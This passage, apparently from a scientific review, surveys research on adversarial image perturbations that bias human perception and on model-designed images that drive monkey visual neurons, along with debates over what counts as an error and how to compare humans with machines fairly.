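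The researchers used six networks to design the perturbations, which they limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. They ran three experiments with about 390 people in each, and each experiment used a different pair of image versions.

| The two versions | Advantage | Remaining doubt | Choices above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less so | The question is natural | One version may just be sharper | 3 to 5 points |
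| A picture pushed toward "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored left to right | Both contain the same amount of noise | One version may look more distorted | 5 to 7 points |
| A picture pushed toward "cat", and one pushed toward "truck" | The same pair serves for both questions | The question may seem absurd | 5 to 7 points |

The third experiment addresses the doubts about the other two. People's choices changed depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so a preference for the sharper or more distorted picture can't explain them on its own.

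The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was reliable even at two steps. At that size, people in the third experiment chose the predicted version 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to design the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If a perturbation determines a share *d* of the choices and the rest are guesses, the predicted version is chosen 50% + *d*/2 of the time. On that assumption, the perturbation determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's.

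An effect this small can't be detected in any one person. Each participant judged 96 pairs, or 24 at each size if the sizes were evenly divided, and chance alone would typically move a score based on 24 choices by about ten percentage points. Averaging across 389 people reduces the typical error to about half a point. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect could still matter if someone applied it on a very large scale. They ask whether an attack could make a person in a photograph look more trustworthy, but this is speculation because they tested only physical categories such as cats and bottles.

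They also tested which type of network produces the perturbations that influence people most. A convolutional network applies small filters to each part of an image, while a self-attention network can compare distant parts directly. The researchers used both types to push the same photographs toward the same category, with a limit of 16 steps. The 396 people who compared the results chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

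Shape may explain the preference. On pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, the self-attention model classified by shape 46.9% of the time and the convolutional one 41.7%. The self-attention model's perturbations also contained more edges, and people tended to prefer whichever version had the stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. When the two versions in a pair came from the same type of network, the bias was 52.5% for self-attention and 51.5% for convolution, a difference that could be due to chance. The simulated retina, which Elsayed's group had thought important, made no reliable difference either.

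### A stronger source of perturbations

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained much larger effects by designing their perturbations on adversarially trained networks. These networks have learned to ignore many of the faint patterns that affect ordinary ones, so a perturbation that changes their output probably has to use more substantial features, which people are also more likely to use.

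The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds without a mask, and the viewer then chose among nine kinds of animal, with no time limit. The main limit on the size of the alterations was 30, on a scale where two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of that size do not affect what people recognise.

Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect at this budget. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For pictures from the internet and social media, they chose it 55% of the time. Blending the original with a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, had no effect.

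These perturbations were not necessarily larger than those of 2018. A length of 30 spread evenly over 150,528 values is 30 / √150,528 = 0.077 per value, or about 20 brightness steps. Elsayed's limit was 32 steps and Veerabadran's was at most 16. However, a limit on total length lets the attacker concentrate the change where it matters most. Spread over a quarter of the picture, the same length comes to about 39 steps per value. Gaziv and colleagues also tried limiting each value separately and judged by eye that the effects were similar. The network's training therefore seems to matter more than the kind of limit.

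The same method can help people. In *L-WISE* (2024), Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, including Gaziv and DiCarlo, designed perturbations that strengthened a picture's correct category. People became more accurate at recognising 16 kinds of animal as the allowed size of the perturbations increased, while standard corrections of lighting and contrast did not help.

Talbot and colleagues then taught beginners to recognise moth species, skin lesions or abnormal colon tissue. The lessons began with easy, enhanced pictures and moved on to harder, less altered ones. In a final test on unaltered pictures, these learners scored 33% to 72% further above chance than a control group, depending on the task, and they finished training 20% to 23% sooner. Because the lessons combined enhancement with a better choice of pictures, it is unclear how much the perturbations contributed to these gains. The improvement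 in recognising animals is more direct evidence that perturbations carry information people can use.

### Does more time protect?

Elsayed and colleagues used only very short exposures, so their experiment could not show that brief viewing caused the errors. Veerabadran's group later gave 50 people a version of the cat-and-dog task with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the control. The difference of 4.6 percentage points is within the 4 to 9 points found with brief viewing. Some of the difference may be because the perturbations hid important parts of the animals, but that could equally have happened in the original experiment.

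Veerabadran's paired photographs swayed people who could look for as long as they wanted. Zhou and Firestone's participants also had unlimited time, although they were mostly guessing a machine's answer rather than reporting what they saw. Gaziv and colleagues varied the exposure from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found that it had little effect on how often their perturbations disrupted people's answers.

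People are therefore vulnerable even without brief viewing. Brief viewing makes a small effect easier to measure, because people who have barely seen a photograph rely less on its main subject. Veerabadran's pairs also make the effect easier to measure, because the main subject doesn't help people choose. Feedback in the brain might still give some protection in the first tenth of a second. Gaziv's experiment cannot rule this out, because without a mask the brain can keep processing an image after it disappears.

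Gaziv's results also help assess Elsayed's two explanations. The adversarially trained networks had no feedback, yet their perturbations changed the answers of people who had 800 milliseconds to look, so feedback does not protect people from everything such networks can find. Different training enabled these networks to find perturbations that work on unhurried viewers, although the second explanation implied that they would need feedback.

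### Deceived viewers or redrawn pictures

It is less clear that Gaziv and colleagues fooled anyone. If an artist paints over a picture of a dog until it looks like a frog, a viewer who says "frog" has described it correctly. Elsayed's group tried to avoid this problem by keeping their perturbations small enough that an unhurried person would still give the original answer. Many of Gaziv's pictures would probably fail that test, since people still gave the new answer after 800 milliseconds. Gaziv and colleagues put "errors" in quotation marks and defined them by the category of the original photograph.

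One reason to call this a weakness is that the pictures were changed by less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, a range within which people had seemed stable. But pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a picture's meaning has changed. A few pen strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and nobody would say that someone who then reads an 8 has been tricked. Talbot's results also suggest that the perturbations change what the picture shows rather than trick the viewer. One of the enhanced moths had visibly larger wing spots, a real feature of its species, and a perturbation toward "frog" presumably adds frog features in the same way.

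The dispute over whose label is the true one affects the scores of networks as well as people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images from common attacks often mislead people even when they have enough time to look. A benchmark that keeps the original label may then mark a network wrong for giving the answer that people would give.

A forced choice among nine animals cannot show whether viewers are mistaken about Gaziv's pictures or are correctly noticing changes in them, because viewers cannot answer "a dog with a frog's markings". Asking people to describe the pictures freely, or to compare them with the originals, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

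Veerabadran's pairs avoid the problem of redrawing, since people made few mistakes when naming a single altered picture, even at 16 steps. But most of the participants' choices were not errors either, because neither of two omelettes is a cat and the question has no right answer. The cat-and-dog task and related tasks remain the best evidence that a perturbation can make people misidentify an object that is still there, and the effect in those tasks was a few percentage points.

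Adversarially trained networks can steer people without necessarily classifying images as people do. Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which such networks confidently disagreed, then gave participants unlimited time to label them. Even when all ten people who saw an image chose the same label, the networks it targeted matched them only 45% to 55% of the time. The figures were similar when people said they were certain. Gaziv's group had instead searched for, and found, changes that affect both networks and people.

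Reznik and colleagues add that black-box attacks on people may miss weaknesses specific to one person. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) takes a step toward finding them. It uses images on the borders between a network's categories to reveal and manipulate differences between people.

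## From 2018: what counts as an error and what makes a comparison fair

A person who sees a frog in an altered photograph of a dog has made an error only if "dog" is still the right answer. A common way to decide the right answer is to use the label people give. But if an adversarial example is an input that machines and people label differently, humans cannot have adversarial examples, because their label is always counted as correct.

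### Who decides the right answer

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, formalized this idea. They compared a classifier with an "oracle" whose labels are always correct. An altered input is an adversarial example if the classifier labels it differently from the original, while the oracle gives both the same label and finds them almost identical. For photographs, the oracle is a group of human annotators. In computer security, it can be a virtual computer that opens a PDF file to determine whether it is malicious. Under this definition, a malicious file could fool a person, but an altered photograph could not, because human annotators determine the photograph's correct label.

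Elsayed and colleagues needed a different definition for their experiments on people with limited viewing time. They defined an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, and a mistake as a departure from the correct answer. The correct answer can be independent of what people say, as it is when the question is whether a number is prime. They also dropped the common requirement that people must not notice the change, because any change that affected what a person saw would fail it. For photographs, they took the correct answer to be the label people gave the unaltered picture, and assumed that their perturbations were too small to change the correct answer.

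Ian Goodfellow, a member of that team who had coined the term "adversarial example", defended the same view in a lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He said that human labels may be the best approximation to the truth in object recognition, but that people make mistakes too and a machine could in principle be harder to fool. He counted his own unaltered photograph of an apple in a mesh bag as an adversarial example, because he had looked for a strange setting that would confuse a program. The program labelled it only "material", and his family were not sure that it was an apple either.

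Goodfellow also explained why researchers limit the size of a perturbation. Paying people to label every attacked image would be slow and expensive, so researchers reuse the original image's label. The limit should therefore be as large as possible without changing the correct label, whether or not people can see the change. This is hard to achieve with a limit on the perturbation's total length. Leaving out the digit 1, the closest pair of different handwritten digits in MNIST is a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart, while random noise that leaves a 4 as a 4 can move it by 4.8. A limit that allows the noise also allows someone to turn the 4 into the 9. A limit on each pixel works better here, because the noise changes no pixel by more than 0.3, while any two different digits differ by at least 0.76 in some pixel.

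In *Adversarial Gain*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) proposed a measure designed to work without a correct answer. It divides the change in a system's output by the change in its input, and flags jumps much larger than those in ordinary data. They suggested "the dress", a famous 2015 photograph, as a possible human case. The real dress was blue and black, so people who saw it as white and gold were wrong about the dress itself. But the measure compares one system's answers to two inputs, and the dress was a single photograph that different people saw differently. A large jump also need not be a mistake, as Henderson and colleagues acknowledge, because a small change can correctly move a borderline case into another category.

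Goodfellow's definition is more useful for asking whether people can be fooled, but in practice it still relies on human labels for photographs, and it works only if the original label also fits the altered picture.

### Patterns that people do not use

A network's wrong answer may still rest on good evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations often exploit patterns that really do predict an object's category. They defined a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. If the label *y* is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, the feature is useful when the average of

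*y* × *f*(*x*)

is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image.

Suppose a measure of ear shape has an average of 0.8 and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. The average is still 0.5 in the worst case, so the feature is robust. A faint texture spread across the whole picture might have an average of 0.9, but tiny changes to thousands of pixels could shift it by 2. The attacker can push that average to −1.1, which makes the texture point to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered photographs, so it doesn't favor ear shape over the texture.

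To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph until a network gave it a randomly chosen label, and recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, such as a dog marked "ship". A new network trained only on these pictures correctly labelled 63.3% of ordinary test photographs. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

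The perturbations might have contained traces of visible features, and Gabriel Goh found that these could account for a small part of the accuracy. In a stricter version of the experiment that avoided this problem, Ilyas and colleagues gave all the pictures in each category the same new label, labelling every dog a cat, for example. Learning from visible features would now lead the network to wrong answers, but it still labelled 43.7% of the test photographs correctly. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also held for real photographs.

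This also helps explain transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same patterns. Across five network designs, those that learned more from the stricter collection were also more vulnerable to attacks designed on the original network. But Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not use predictive patterns and did not transfer, so reliance on such patterns cannot be the only cause of vulnerability.

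Other researchers dispute how real these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns are much less useful to networks trained without labels, and may be shortcuts that suit one kind of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that some patterns look meaningless alone but are closely tied to meaningful ones, which might explain why faint perturbations slightly bias human choices. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss the patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough or because they cannot combine fine details from across an image.

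Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, because people find the network's behaviour strange when it does not match their own idea of which images are similar. This explains well why the network relies on patterns that seem strange to people, but it does not make the network's answers right. If an attacker adds a cat's texture to a photograph of a dog, the animal photographed was still a dog. The network is responding to an artificially altered cue, like the gull that worked harder for a partner with an enlarged bill spot.

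### Answers that should have changed

A network can also be wrong because it keeps the same answer when the correct answer changes, a failure called excessive invariance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and overly robust networks still called it a 3. Jacobsen had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more prone to this failure than undefended ones.

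The problem arises when the budget is too large for a particular image. Suppose the nearest 5 to a certain 3 is at a distance of 4. A network that gives the same answer to everything within a distance of 6 must misclassify that 5 as a 3. With a budget of 3, the network no longer has to make this mistake, but harmless noise at a distance of 5 may fool it. A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as classifying the images. If images with the same human label were always closer together than images with different labels, a program could classify any new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

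Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that took an image of a digit, found the most similar digit of a different class after small shifts and rotations, and copied part of the difference into the original. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the full range, 37% of the program's changes and 88% of the researcher's were successful.

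The team then tested a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change within this limit could alter its correct label. On the program's 100 images, the network's label matched the original 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the network's label would stay the same, and people's labels had changed. Adversarially trained networks had the same problem. On images where the program had changed people's labels, an undefended network matched the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five networks built to be robust.

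A network can become this robust by relying on features that are hard to alter but have little to do with what people mean by a category. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained to resist large perturbations still agreed with them less often than an undefended network did.

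In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) took invariance to an extreme by altering CIFAR-10 photographs until they looked like coloured noise, while the network still gave the original label with almost complete confidence. A second network, which Borji had not targeted, recognised 48.5% of the most heavily altered images. In a pilot, five people also did worse than the targeted network. Adversarial training did not prevent the attack. By Elsayed's standard the targeted network made no errors, since the original photographs did show those objects. But that standard was meant for small perturbations, and here it counts a label as correct even though the object is no longer visible.

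### People on a benchmark for machines

Each pixel in Tramèr's digits could change by up to 102 of the 255 brightness steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examined whether the original labels can also become wrong at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of eight steps. In 2024 the researchers' best network correctly labelled 7,371 of 10,000 attacked photographs, and three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 it got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled all the others correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, which works out at about 64% on the images they actually saw. They did better on the unaltered versions, so the poor quality of the tiny photographs was not the only difficulty.

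The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. An image counted as valid if one person had given the original label with high confidence, or if at least two of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) had given it. In 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. As with Gaziv's pictures, we cannot tell from the labels whether the perturbation fooled these people or turned the image into a picture of a different object.

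Removing the invalid images raised the same network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human score from 90.5% to 96.5%. Another network, which reached 75.0% in 2025, should therefore be compared with a human score of perhaps 90% instead of 100%. The human figure is rough because it relies on three raters from the research team and an assumption about the images they did not see.

It also does not show how people would do under an attack designed for them, as the researchers point out. Comparing the raters with the targeted network would be unfair to the network, which got all 2,629 images wrong by definition. GPT-4 is a better comparison because it was not the target either. It labelled 44% of the images correctly, 20 percentage points fewer than the raters, though newer models may have closed this gap.

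### Making the conditions equal

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied a distinction from the study of language and child development. Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. A fluent speaker may stumble over a sentence when tired without having forgotten any grammar. A difference between people and machines in one test therefore shows a difference in ability only if both were tested under comparable conditions. Researchers can make a comparison fairer by giving machines human limits, as Elsayed's simulated retina did, or by giving people a machine's limits, for example by making them choose from its list of labels.

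The way people have to answer can hide what they perceive. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues garbled spoken commands so badly that none of their listeners could write them down, although a speech-recognition program still recognized them. Lepori and Firestone used the same method to make new clips in *Can you hear me now?* (2020), but asked listeners easier questions. They recruited 100 people for each of five experiments and excluded those who failed checks of attention or sound quality. Guessing would give 50% correct answers in every row of the table.

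| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Pick the speech from a clip and the same clip played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a well-known phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, with the choices hidden until the clip has finished | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

People clearly heard more than their failure to write down the commands suggested. But if they fully understood some of the sums and guessed the rest, they understood only about 29% of them. Even this may be too high, because a listener who catches only "eight plus" can rule out an answer of 3. If the standard is the words that Carlini's team recorded, the human listeners made the mistake, because the program recognised those words.

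Easy questions can mislead in the opposite direction. The dispute over Zhou and Firestone's fooling images was largely about how much the choice of wrong answers can affect people's agreement with a machine. A fair test gives people and machines the same options. Researchers can easily do this by comparing a network's scores for only the two labels that people saw. Machines may need more sensitive tests too. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that a task's extra demands can hide a language model's abilities.

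Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, re-examined three kinds of comparison. In one, earlier researchers had cropped photographs to the smallest piece people could still recognise. They found that cropping slightly further made recognition drop sharply for people but not for networks. However, the pieces had been chosen to suit people. When Funke and colleagues searched for the smallest pieces each network could recognise, the networks' recognition also dropped sharply with further cropping.

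In another case, researchers had suggested that a network needs feedback to judge whether two shapes are the same. Funke and colleagues found that a network without feedback could learn such tasks, so the brain's use of feedback does not prove that the task requires it. The remaining case showed the risk of assuming that a machine solves a problem as people do. A network learned to tell closed outlines from open ones and appeared to use the whole shape, but further tests showed that small local details were enough.

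Viewing time is harder to equalise. A standard classifier processes an image once, and no human viewing time is equivalent to that. The best solution is probably to test people at several exposure times, as Gaziv's group did, and report all the results. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that people get tired and cannot set aside what they already know, while an algorithm can repeat a task indefinitely.

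Attackers should also have equal knowledge of the people and the networks they attack. An attack designed with a network's own weights is much stronger than one designed on another network and then transferred, and attacks on people always have to transfer. People should therefore be compared with a network that the attacker did not use to design the attack. By that measure, people still did far better in Veerabadran's experiment with paired photographs.

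Budgets also have to be on the same scale. Gaziv's limit of 30 equals about 20 brightness steps per value only if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They must, because the typical distance between two photographs is 130, which is about 85 steps per value on that scale. On a scale from 0 to 255, it would be a third of a step, and any two photographs would look the same. The number of pixels matters too. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, a limit of 30 would be about 138 steps per value.

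A comparison can be too generous to people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. Researchers make this mistake when they design a benchmark on the assumption that people would label every attacked photograph correctly.

### Images that separate networks from people

Researchers can also compare people and networks using images far from any ordinary photograph, such as metamers. A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but produces the same response, as when a mixture of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow light. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks by adjusting noise until a chosen layer responded as it did to a natural image or sound. If a network ignored the same differences as people do, people would recognise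 its metamers. They could not recognise many of those that matched the late layers, although metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise. According to Reznik and colleagues, people were best at recognising the metamers that other networks could also recognise. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network.

In 2020 Tal Golan and colleagues created controversial stimuli, images designed to make two networks disagree, for networks trained on digits and small photographs. When an adversarially trained network disagreed with an ordinary one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. When two adversarially trained networks disagreed, the images often showed nothing that people could recognise, so asking people to label them was not a fair test.

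Reznik's team, which included Golan, avoided this by searching among the outputs of BigGAN, a program that generates photo-like pictures. They used eight categories, including lions, race cars and container ships, and scored the networks only on the two labels that people could choose between. Each of the four robust networks matched people's answers about half the time on the images that targeted it. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other people who saw the same image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous.

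The four networks' scores had to average 50%, but a network that judged the images as people do could have scored about 86%, with the other three averaging 38%. None of the four scored close to 86%. When the researchers also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks' judgments weakly resembled people's.

These images had no original photograph, so the only correct labels were the ones people gave, and the networks' answers are better described as disagreements with people than as errors. The comparison was also unequal because the search targeted only the networks. On images that targeted other networks, the same four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. The seventeen networks that the search did not target agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. Among those seventeen, the networks that resisted attacks better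 were not significantly closer to people.

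## From 2019: stimuli designed by models to drive brain cells

When people and networks label an image differently, researchers cannot tell from the labels where in the visual system the difference arises. In monkeys, they can record from neurons directly. A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. Since 2019, several teams have used artificial networks to design images that raise or lower the firing rates of chosen neurons.

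### A loop between the animal and the model

In most of these experiments, researchers show natural images to a monkey, record the firing rates of its neurons, and pass the same images through an image classifier. For each neuron, they find the weighted sum of one network layer's outputs that best matches its firing rate. The result is an encoding model, which predicts how the neuron will respond to any image. The researchers then use the model's gradient to alter an image so that the predicted rate rises, as in an attack on a classifier. They show the new image to the monkey and compare the neuron's response with the prediction. This is still a black-box attack through a substitute model, but the substitute is fitted to recordings from the target's own neurons.

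In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used this method on neurons in V4, an intermediate stage of the visual system. According to *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), some of their synthetic images activated chosen neurons more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic images did. Others were designed to activate one neuron while leaving the other recorded neurons quiet. They did this better than the naturalistic images, though not perfectly.

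Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, designed stimuli without an encoding model. They used a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and began with 40 lists that produced grey textures. A monkey saw each picture for a tenth of a second. The program kept the ten lists whose pictures drew the strongest neural response and made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly altering the old ones. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours.

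The team ran 46 such experiments in the IT cortex of six monkeys. Responses to the synthetic pictures changed significantly in 45 of them, and the average increase was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. In 25 experiments, the strongest responses to evolved pictures and to natural images differed significantly, and the evolved picture produced the stronger one in 24 of them. One site fired about four spikes per second more for photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown than for its evolved pictures.

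Some evolved pictures contained something like a face or a body, while others resembled no known object. They are supernormal stimuli for single neurons, at least compared with the natural images tested. The comparison used at most 2,550 natural images per site, and a larger set might have included one that activated the neuron more strongly than the evolved picture. When Ponce and colleagues tried the method on an artificial network, most evolved pictures activated their target units more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs. But the method builds pictures from scratch, so it cannot show how much a small change to an ordinary photograph can alter a neuron's response.

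### Face cells and human answers

Yuan and colleagues altered existing pictures and tested whether the changes affected people's answers as well as monkeys' neurons. They recorded from face patches, which are clusters of IT neurons that respond much more to faces than to other objects. A simple classifier using only the neurons' responses could tell unaltered human faces from monkey faces about 98% of the time. The researchers then altered human faces and counted how many the classifier labeled as monkey faces. They also asked people to sort the altered faces, giving them at least a second to look and up to four seconds to answer.

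They measured each change by averaging the squared differences in pixel values. The limit was 800, which corresponds to a typical change of 28 brightness steps in a pixel. Replacing a human face with the most similar of 250 monkey faces would have required a change of about 2,800.

One of the best methods for turning human faces into monkey faces used an encoding model fitted to 22 neurons in one monkey. At the largest budget, 28 steps, the resulting pictures were classified as monkey faces 19% of the time based on the neurons' responses and 64% of the time by people. Perturbations designed to fool ordinary image classifiers had almost no effect on either measure. A model of monkey neurons can therefore find changes that affect people's judgments, although changes of this size are visible and some of the pictures may really have looked more like monkeys.

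Blending in a real face worked better in two other tests, leading people to report a human face in up to 77% of altered monkey faces and 94% of altered noise patterns. These results are weaker evidence of deception, since a face blended into noise is still a picture of a face.

The researchers estimated how large a change was needed for half of the pictures to succeed. For altered human faces, the estimate was 750 for people and 2.1 for networks, a ratio of more than 350. These numbers are averages of squares, so the changes themselves had to be about 19 times as large for people. Yuan and colleagues caution that the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because they could search for attacks on the networks much more thoroughly. For noise patterns, people needed a smaller change than the networks to report a face, an estimated 70 compared with 5,310. However, the networks had to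 rank "human face" above about 1,000 other labels, while people had only two choices.

### How far a small change can move a neuron

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) searched for much smaller perturbations and kept improving their model of the neurons as they went. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT cortex. A site is the tip of one electrode, which usually picks up signals from several neurons.

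If *r*(*x*) is a site's response to image *x*, its sensitivity at that image is

*s*(*x*, *ε*) = the largest value of |*r*(*x*) − *r*(*x* + *δ*)|,

where *δ* is any perturbation whose total length is at most *ε*. The researchers averaged this over many images and divided it by *σ*, the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered images. A result of 1 means that the worst perturbation typically moves the site by one standard deviation of its ordinary variation. The division makes it possible to compare a neuron, measured in spikes per second, with a unit in a network, whose output has no physical unit.

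The team started with an adversarially trained network and random weights connecting it to the 21 sites. For each site they computed one perturbation to raise the predicted response and another to lower it, and kept the one with the larger predicted effect. The monkey saw the original and altered images in random order for 100 milliseconds each, in sessions that averaged five hours. For six days, the researchers refitted the whole model to the new recordings after each session, then designed attacks on new images for the next day. With a budget of 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

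A budget of 1 is very small. Spread evenly over a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness step, and turning a single black pixel white would exceed it. When 50 people saw two pictures in quick succession and judged whether they were identical, they were right 51% of the time for perturbations of this size, and guessing would give 50%.

The responses of units in an ordinary network, ResNet-50, changed by more than ten times their normal variation on average. The sites in IT cortex were about a tenth as sensitive, which fits the usual belief that brains are more robust. But the units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

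The researchers also tested whether a site's preference for certain objects survives small changes to the pictures. They took pictures from the category that a site responded to least (dogs, for one site) and perturbed them to raise its response. On average, a perturbation of length 4 raised the response to the level of the site's favourite category. At a length of 10, or about 6.6 brightness steps per value, 17 sites averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their favourite categories. The altered pictures usually did not look like members of those categories. A description such as "this neuron prefers faces" may therefore not hold for slightly altered photographs, even if it is accurate for ordinary ones.

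### Why the true sensitivity may be higher

The definition uses the worst possible perturbation, but researchers can only measure the worst one they find. Guo and colleagues had exact gradients for the networks and kept the best of 100 attempts of 250 steps each. For the monkey they had only an imperfect model, so stronger perturbations probably exist, and the measured figure for IT cortex is a lower bound on its vulnerability.

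Their way of handling noise also keeps the figure low. They counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the model predicted and negative if it went the other way. If four perturbations each change a site's firing rate by 10 spikes per second, but the model gets one direction wrong, the estimate is (10 + 10 + 10 − 10) / 4 = 5, half the true value. The researchers used signed changes because a neuron fires slightly differently each time it sees the same picture, so an average of absolute differences would be above zero even if the perturbations did nothing.

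Better attacks could only widen the gap between the IT sites and the two adversarially trained networks. The comparison is still based on few sites and concerns single units rather than whole systems.

An animal's recognition can be robust even if its individual neurons are sensitive to small perturbations, because recognition depends on many neurons and each perturbation was designed for one site. Suppose 100 neurons all respond strongly to dogs, and the brain detects a dog by averaging their responses. A perturbation that raises only one neuron by two standard deviations moves the average by just 0.02. If each neuron is sensitive to a different faint pattern, an attacker who splits a perturbation of the same size among all 100 patterns moves each neuron by 0.2 (2 / √100). A real dog raises all of them strongly at once. However, if the neurons are sensitive to the same pattern, one perturbation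 can move them together, and averaging gives no protection.

Guo and colleagues leave both possibilities open: an unknown mechanism may correct the errors, or monkeys' recognition may be less robust than it seems.

### Moving some neurons and not others

The next step was to control several neurons at once. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to shift the activity of chosen IT neurons while leaving nearby ones unaffected. On the first day of each experiment, they showed a monkey more than 10,000 natural images and recorded from about ten sites. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings and used it to perturb new images. The next day, they recorded the responses to the original and perturbed versions of the new images. They ran six experiments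 in three monkeys.

They measured the intended effect and the side effects separately. For a target pattern *u*, scaled to a length of one, and changes *Δ* at *n* sites, the intended effect is the part of *Δ* along *u*. The side effect is the length of the remainder divided by √(*n* − 1). For example, if the goal is to raise only the first of three sites, and the sites change by 3, 0.5 and −0.5 standard deviations, the intended effect is 3 and the side effect is √(0.25 + 0.25) / √2 = 0.5.

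In one experiment with seven sites, the researchers targeted three of them in turn. The table gives responses in spikes per second.

| Target | Range for 50 unaltered images | Average for the perturbed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 54–294 | 514 |
| Site 2 | 78–223 | 252 |
| Site 3 | 27–164 | 152 |

The changes at the other sites were usually close to zero. When the goal was to raise activity at a combination of sites, the average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations, on a scale where the whole normal range spans roughly four. The side effects averaged about one standard deviation for single images, but about half that when the changes were averaged over images, because they differed from image to image and partly cancelled.

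The precision was therefore good but far from complete. The average may be too high for a typical combination, because in three of the four experiments on combinations, the team tested the eight that the model rated easiest and the two that it rated hardest. The effect on other neurons is unknown, since the team recorded from about ten sites in a region with roughly ten million neurons.

The researchers judged the perturbations nearly invisible by eye, but did not test whether the monkeys saw a difference. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many states of IT cortex may correspond to the same perception, which would let firing change greatly without changing what the animal sees.

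The method also worked on sequences of image crops that imitated a monkey looking around a scene. Each crop needed its own perturbation, because the model predicted that a single pattern added to every image would have no net effect. Anyone using the technique outside the laboratory would have to know what the viewer was about to see and compute the perturbation before they saw it. Gaziv and colleagues imagine doing this with augmented-reality glasses, perhaps to improve the wearer's mental state, but call the idea speculative.

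### Good predictors can be poor controllers

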